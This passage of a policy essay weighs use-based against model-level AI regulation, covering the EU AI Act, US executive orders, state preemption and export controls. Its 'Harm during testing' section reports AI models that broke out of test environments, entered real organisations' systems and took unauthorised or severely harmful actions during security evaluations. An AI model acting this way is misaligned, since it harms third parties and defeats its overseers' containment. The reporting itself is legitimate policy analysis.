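The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gave Strayer part of what he wanted. It does not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but developers of these models have documentation duties regardless of how the models are used. The Act sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of them. Their developers must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including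 by trying to make them misbehave. The Act specifically mentions risks from development as well as from use.

The Commission can now enforce these duties for newer models, but models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU disagreed with Strayer on the central question, deciding that a model can be risky enough to regulate before anyone chooses a use for it.

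### The Biden order and the AI Safety Institute

The US government briefly took a similar approach. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed seven weeks after the hearing, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training plans, security and safety tests. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The law firm expected that the reporting and testing rules would not apply to most AI.

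The reason was that the duty had a high threshold. Until the Commerce Department chose a better definition, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common way to estimate that figure is to multiply the number of adjustable values in a model by the number of pieces of text it learns from, then by six. A model with one trillion adjustable values, trained on 17 trillion pieces of text, would just exceed the threshold.

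CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, published notes that help explain why the order dealt with models rather than uses. In them, Paul Scharre wrote that training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying one may cost only a few hundred. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else can cheaply undo that training. A rule limited to the developer's intended uses would not address this.

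Industry groups were divided over the order. Axios reported that TechNet praised it and NetChoice criticized it, and that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that had welcomed the order. BSA (2023) approved of it but repeated that Congress still needed to legislate.

Two of Strayer's colleagues gave ITI's view, and Strayer does not appear to have commented publicly. Lang (2023), in *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang*, supported the order's attempt to balance innovation with accountability and its reliance on agencies that already knew their sectors. She questioned the use of the Defense Production Act to demand company information, and asked who would collect it, why, and how they would protect it. She also doubted that computing power was "necessarily an indicator of risk".

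Lang had a point about the threshold. Computing power is convenient for deciding whom to ask for information because it is easy to measure before a model is finished. But it is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it.

Two days after the order, ITI's chief executive argued in *Written Statement of Jason Oxman* (Oxman, 2023) that Congress should regulate uses of technology and not whole classes of it. But he also conceded that developers are "best positioned to manage model-level risks". This concession fits poorly with a purely use-based approach, because if some risks exist at the level of the model, it is hard to see why every legal duty should begin only at deployment.

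The administration also created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop ways of evaluating them. This was close to the measurement work Strayer had asked government to support. In October 2024, after Strayer had left ITI, the group helped organise a letter urging Congress to give the Institute a permanent legal basis.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule on regular reporting. In June 2025 the department renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on national security and competitiveness.

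### Harm during testing

Incidents in 2026 raised a problem that the 2023 hearing had barely touched. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had broken out of a test environment.

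Anthropic gave a fuller account in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and added a fourth case. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did. This is Anthropic's account of its own failures, and METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate.

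The first step of Strayer's test is hard to apply here because the models were being tested during development. There was no customer, and one of the four models was an internal research model. Rules that take effect only when a company deploys a product would have come too late for the organisations affected. In an answer about malicious users at the hearing, Strayer suggested that people who were only experimenting and had no plans for commercial deployment might face a lower standard. He was probably thinking of small businesses and hobbyists, but an exemption worded that way could also cover a large company's most dangerous experiments.

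A defender of use-based rules can reply that testing is itself a use. Anthropic ran the models for a particular purpose, which made it the deployer as well as the developer. Congress could classify security tests by autonomous AI as high-risk and require companies to isolate them, monitor them and report any escape. This reply has some support, because Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents and that the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Strayer's later steps could also work here, since a review of computer crime and negligence law might find that nothing clearly requires a company to isolate its tests or report an escape.

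Isolation would not solve everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a model took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. A rule for such tests would have to limit what the model may do online.

The larger difficulty is that the risk depends on the model even when the use stays the same. Anthropic later tested several models in a simulation of one incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original case, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts real behaviour, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. The company suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, and a count of computing operations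 would not reveal those changes. A regulator deciding how strictly to control a test would therefore need information from the developer about how the particular model behaves.

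## State laws, foreign rules and competition with China

Strayer wanted AI rules to be narrow partly because he feared that strict ones would drive developers and investment abroad and make the United States lose its lead. In written testimony, he supported this argument with figures on AI's economic value, its importance to companies and the falling cost of training it.

### The figures behind the argument

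Strayer's largest figure was the $14 trillion to $25 trillion that he said AI could add to the world economy "in the years ahead", citing a June 2023 report by McKinsey, a consultancy. McKinsey estimated what AI could be worth in a single year if companies used it widely. Its total for specific business uses was about $14 trillion to $22 trillion, which rose to about $17 trillion to $26 trillion when it added general gains in workers' productivity. Strayer's range appears to run from the low end of the first total to roughly the high end of the second. Neither total measures the United States' share of the gain or how much of the gain a transparency rule would put at risk.

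He also cited an Accenture survey of 1,500 executives, in which 84 percent said AI was critical to their growth and 73 percent said they risked going out of business if they could not scale it up. Accenture, which sells AI consulting, published the survey in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The survey asked about the next five years, which passed without a wave of bankruptcies among companies slow to adopt AI. It is evidence of what executives believed and has little to do with regulation.

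The third figure matters most for the claim that developers can move. Strayer wrote that the cost of the computing needed to train AI would fall by an estimated 70 percent a year, but gave no source. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $2.7 million after three years. The cost of training a model of fixed ability may well fall that fast, because chips and training methods keep improving. But the most advanced models became more expensive to train in those years, because developers used far more computing power for each new one.

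Cheap training would let a small company work almost anywhere, especially one that started from an open model. The largest developers would find it harder to relocate. Flynn (2026), an ITI executive who testified two years after Strayer left, pointed out in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* that training a cutting-edge model takes power, cooling, networking and a data centre as well as chips.

Moving also does not exempt a company from rules that apply wherever it sells. If the vendor of the hiring tool moved from Denver to Singapore, it would still have to follow the EU AI Act when it sold the tool to a French retailer. Strayer's argument therefore applies better to rules on research and training than to rules on what companies tell their customers.

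### Investment since the rules arrived

California is the most obvious place to look for companies leaving, since its SB 53 has applied to the largest developers since January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all kept their headquarters there. Spending was already high before the law. ITI (2025) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report on $400 billion of AI spending by the largest technology companies. In June 2026 Flynn told senators that ITI's members were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. He also cited a forecast that the country would receive 40 percent of a projected $7 trillion of worldwide investment in data centres over four years.

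SB 53 has not visibly frightened investors, but it mostly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents. Investors might respond differently to a licensing system.

The effect of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules on investment is still unknown because Europe has postponed most of them. Europe was already far behind the United States in AI investment before it adopted the Act. Apple and Meta held back some AI products from Europe in 2024, although they blamed competition and privacy law. This suggests that regulation can delay products, which harms customers, but it isn't evidence that developers move away.

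### Aligning rules across borders

Strayer proposed basing national rules on the same international standards to address conflicts between them. A vendor that sells its hiring tool in three countries could then test it once and use the results in all of them. Espinel made a similar argument at the hearing, where she called inconsistent rules around the world an avoidable problem.

Hickenlooper asked Strayer in writing why American leadership on AI mattered internationally. In his answer, printed by the Senate Commerce Committee, Strayer said that the potential for rules to diverge was great, and that the United States should work with allies to keep them "interoperable and aligned to the extent possible". He named two efforts that the country should stay involved in:

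- The G7 Hiroshima AI Process, which the Group of Seven large democracies began in May 2023. That October it produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code asks them to test for risks, report what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents.
- The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts founded in 2020 to work on responsible AI. It joined forces with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in 2024.

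Both could produce common principles but could not make companies follow them. International meetings have since turned from safety towards investment, adoption and national control of technology, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But the think tank found signs of agreement that developers of the most advanced models should adopt and publish a safety framework. This is the kind of alignment Strayer wanted, although much of it has come from binding laws in Europe and the American states.

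Alignment with foreign rules is also in some tension with the rest of his case. If other countries adopt strict rules, the United States can't both match them and keep its own rules light. The international standards Strayer prefers ease this tension only where governments are willing to base their laws on them. He told Blackburn that he hoped the coming ISO standard would be the "bedrock" for the EU's law, but that the EU had not settled the matter.

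### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024, around the time Strayer left ITI. The law used much of the approach he and Espinel had recommended. It focused on high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs and loans, and gave developers and deployers different duties.

According to SIIA's *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, developers had to publish a list of their high-risk systems. Deployers had to keep a risk management policy, assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial change, and give consumers information about the system. The woman the retailer rejected would have received a notice, and the retailer would have needed a documented review of the tool.

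Unions, civil liberties groups and consumer organisations supported the law. In the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, they praised its broad definition of covered systems, which would make it harder for companies to avoid the law, and its direct notice to people about the role AI played in a decision. SIIA, a software trade association, thought the law needed more work.

ITI does not appear to have published a position on the Act. It is not listed among the signatories of a joint industry letter to the governor, published by the financial services association AFSA (2024), though TechNet and CCIA both signed.

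In August 2025, Colorado's legislature delayed the law by five months, to the end of June 2026, which CCIA (2025) supported. Because of the delay, there is little evidence so far from Colorado on whether a law like this drives companies away. Colorado's experience does show that people can agree on risk-based regulation in principle and still disagree about which decisions are high-risk and how much paperwork each should require.

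### Preempting state laws

Strayer wanted a federal privacy law that would preempt, or displace, state privacy laws, but he does not appear to have said whether Congress should also preempt state AI laws. His warning against conflicting layers of regulation could support doing so, but few states had AI laws in 2023, and he may not have considered the question.

After Strayer left ITI, its chief executive, Jason Oxman, urged President Trump and Congress on 10 December 2025 to create a "clear, preemptive national framework" so that businesses would not have to deal with "fifty different regulatory regimes". MLex carried the statement in *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025).

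How much this would save depends on how different the state laws are. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the main bills on advanced AI in California, New York and Michigan, and found that all three would require large developers to publish safety and security protocols with similar contents, so a developer could probably write one document and adapt it for each state. ITI's complaint is more convincing for a product like the hiring tool, because states may disagree about what counts as a high-risk decision and the vendor could need a different assessment for each.

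In May 2025, forty state attorneys general from both parties objected that Congress's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation would remove their laws without replacing them. The Senate voted 99–1 to drop the proposal. In a letter opposing another attempt to override state laws that December, the National Whistleblower Center (2025) argued that doing so would remove protections for employees who report dangers at AI companies.

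Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to take action against state AI laws, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration would have to convince a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), Ropes & Gray considered success far from certain. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026).

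In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act, adding to a growing number of proposals in Congress. The draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that many state laws would have survived, including those on companion chatbots, but that the draft could have displaced three states' laws on developers of advanced models.

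Critics disagreed about whether the draft was worth saving. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a group of organisations called the ban on state regulation "the heart of this proposal" and urged Congress to pass the useful provisions separately. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal safety framework for advanced AI so far, but that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

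Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in July with the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as a "risk-based" national framework. The newsletter Policy Gradients explains that the act would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

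By December the politics had changed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three federal proposals, none of which has become law: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

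These bills would set a minimum standard that states could exceed, so they would not give ITI the single national rule that Oxman asked for. But they would avoid a risk of combining preemption with Strayer's gap analysis. If Congress displaced state laws first and then decided that existing federal law was good enough, or never finished its review, people could lose state protections without gaining federal ones. A single standard is easier to defend when Congress has already written one that covers the same harms as the state laws.

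### Export controls and investment limits

Senator Moran asked Strayer whether the United States could protect its lead by denying China technology and investment. Moran had two measures in mind.

A Commerce Department rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell chips above certain performance levels, or equipment for making advanced chips, to China. In August 2023, President Biden signed an order directing the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and to require investors to report others. The Treasury was still writing the details at the time of the hearing.

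In his answers in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Strayer supported controls but wanted them narrow. He said the United States should concentrate on "running faster" to reach each new generation of technology first. He wanted controls aimed at military uses and at technology with both military and civilian uses, and he said government should consult companies to minimize the damage to their revenue and future research. He called the chip rule "quite robust" and thought it was smart to start with narrow investment limits and expand them if necessary.

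He also wanted allies to adopt similar measures. Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan had joined in on semiconductors, he said, but no country had on investment. If the United States acted alone, investors might fund these technologies from other countries. Strayer had spent part of his State Department career persuading allies to avoid Chinese 5G suppliers.

ITI's position in 2026 was similar. Flynn told senators that China was using chipmaking machines bought legally from American allies to produce AI chips and develop its own more advanced machines. This is good evidence for Strayer's point about allies, because American companies lost the sales and China got the equipment anyway. Flynn also argued that foreign sales pay for American research, citing an industry figure that about three-quarters of US semiconductor sales in 2023 were abroad. But that figure includes every foreign market, so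 it does not measure what a control on China alone would cost.

Revenue and security can conflict, which is a problem for Strayer's approach. The same chip can train a shopping recommendation system or a model for planning cyberattacks, and the seller may not know which the buyer intends. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed a chip for China that stayed under the rule's limit on how fast chips could exchange data. The chip protected Nvidia's sales but gave China nearly the same computing power. The Commerce Department tightened the rule five weeks after Strayer testified.

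Even a narrowly targeted export control depends on knowing where the chips go. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of it. Six months earlier, Flynn had opposed a bill that would make companies track exported AI chips, arguing that it could increase foreign fears that Washington controls American technology. He may be right about those fears, but without tracking, it is hard to limit export controls to military users, as Strayer wanted.

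Strict export controls also have a drawback, since they give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers and help those suppliers improve. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones, and Huawei was making far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Supporters of controls can point to China's chip shortage, while opponents can point out that the shortage has done little to hold back Chinese models.

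### What the race with China can justify

Senator Cruz asked Strayer in writing what would happen if the United States failed to innovate faster than China. Strayer answered that China would use its state-owned companies and the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of overseas investment, to spread its AI abroad. He said this could establish practices that weaken human rights and worsen mass surveillance. He also cited a Department of Homeland Security warning that China was likely to use malware developed with AI, which could enable larger attacks on American infrastructure.

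These are serious reasons to care who leads in AI, but they do not show that any particular transparency rule would change who leads, and Strayer did not try to show this in his answer. Without that step, the argument works equally well against every rule, including the privacy law he wanted. Cruz made the argument in this general form when he wrote that the country must "accept some level of risk" to keep innovating.

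It would be fairer to judge a rule by how much time or money developers would lose to it and what people would gain from it. Requiring a notice on a chatbot could hardly affect competition with China, but a licensing system that delayed every new model by a year might affect it a great deal.

Chinese companies have also built strong AI models under regulation, which weakens the idea that a country that regulates AI will fall behind. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a month before the hearing, and require security assessments for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. Thierer, who opposed heavy regulation, told the subcommittee that China's approach was "top-down, command-and-control". The rules serve censorship as well as safety, and they may have slowed Chinese companies.

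Regulation might help American companies compete. Hickenlooper said at the hearing that developers would struggle at home and abroad without appropriate guardrails, and Espinel agreed that trust was important for competing. Strayer also believed that trust increases the use of AI. In 2026 Flynn reported that allies were worried about the security, privacy and reliability of American technology. He considered these worries unfounded, but independent evidence of a system's performance would probably ease them more than a company's assurance.

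Flynn's recommendations to Congress were mostly about other obstacles, such as electricity, building permits, skilled workers and critical minerals. He said China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than a third of the American grid.
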